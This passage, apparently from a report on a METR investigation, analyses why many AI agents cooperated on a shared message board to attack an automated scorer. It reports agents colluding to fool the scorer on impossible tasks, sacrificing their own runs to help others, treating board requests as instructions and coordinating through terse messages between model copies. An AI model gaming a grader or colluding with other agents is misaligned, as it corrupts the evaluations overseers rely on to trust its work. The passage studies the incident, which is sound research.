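Promises seem to have had some influence even though nothing enforced them. One agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to delay. Another agent urged it to keep its promise. The first agent's written reasoning suggests that it decided to go ahead, but METR didn't establish whether it ran the experiment.

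A shared goal could explain much of this cooperation. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and a general way to fool the automated scorer would have helped them all. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer, while 21 wanted to help other agents or return a favour. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

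The agents that ended their own runs to help others may also have had little to lose. Some of them believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One reasoned that its own utility was perhaps "already near zero", which made the sacrifice rational, although Duclaux and colleagues describe such sacrifices as apparently irrational for the individual. An agent with so little to lose gains almost nothing by defecting, so its choice isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma.

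Training is another possible explanation. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. They may have kept doing so in a situation where nobody wanted it, or treated requests on the board as instructions.

The agents often understood messages that seemed to METR too brief to make sense alone, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A copy can predict another copy's response by considering how it would respond itself, without inspecting that copy. The incident therefore doesn't show that agents with different designs could coordinate this well without transparency.

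These influences were all present at once, so the records can't separate them. Separating them would require testing, for example, unrelated models with the same goal and message board, or copies of one model with conflicting goals. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and METR could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. METR's account also concentrates on agents that used the board, and those agents may have been unusually inclined to cooperate.
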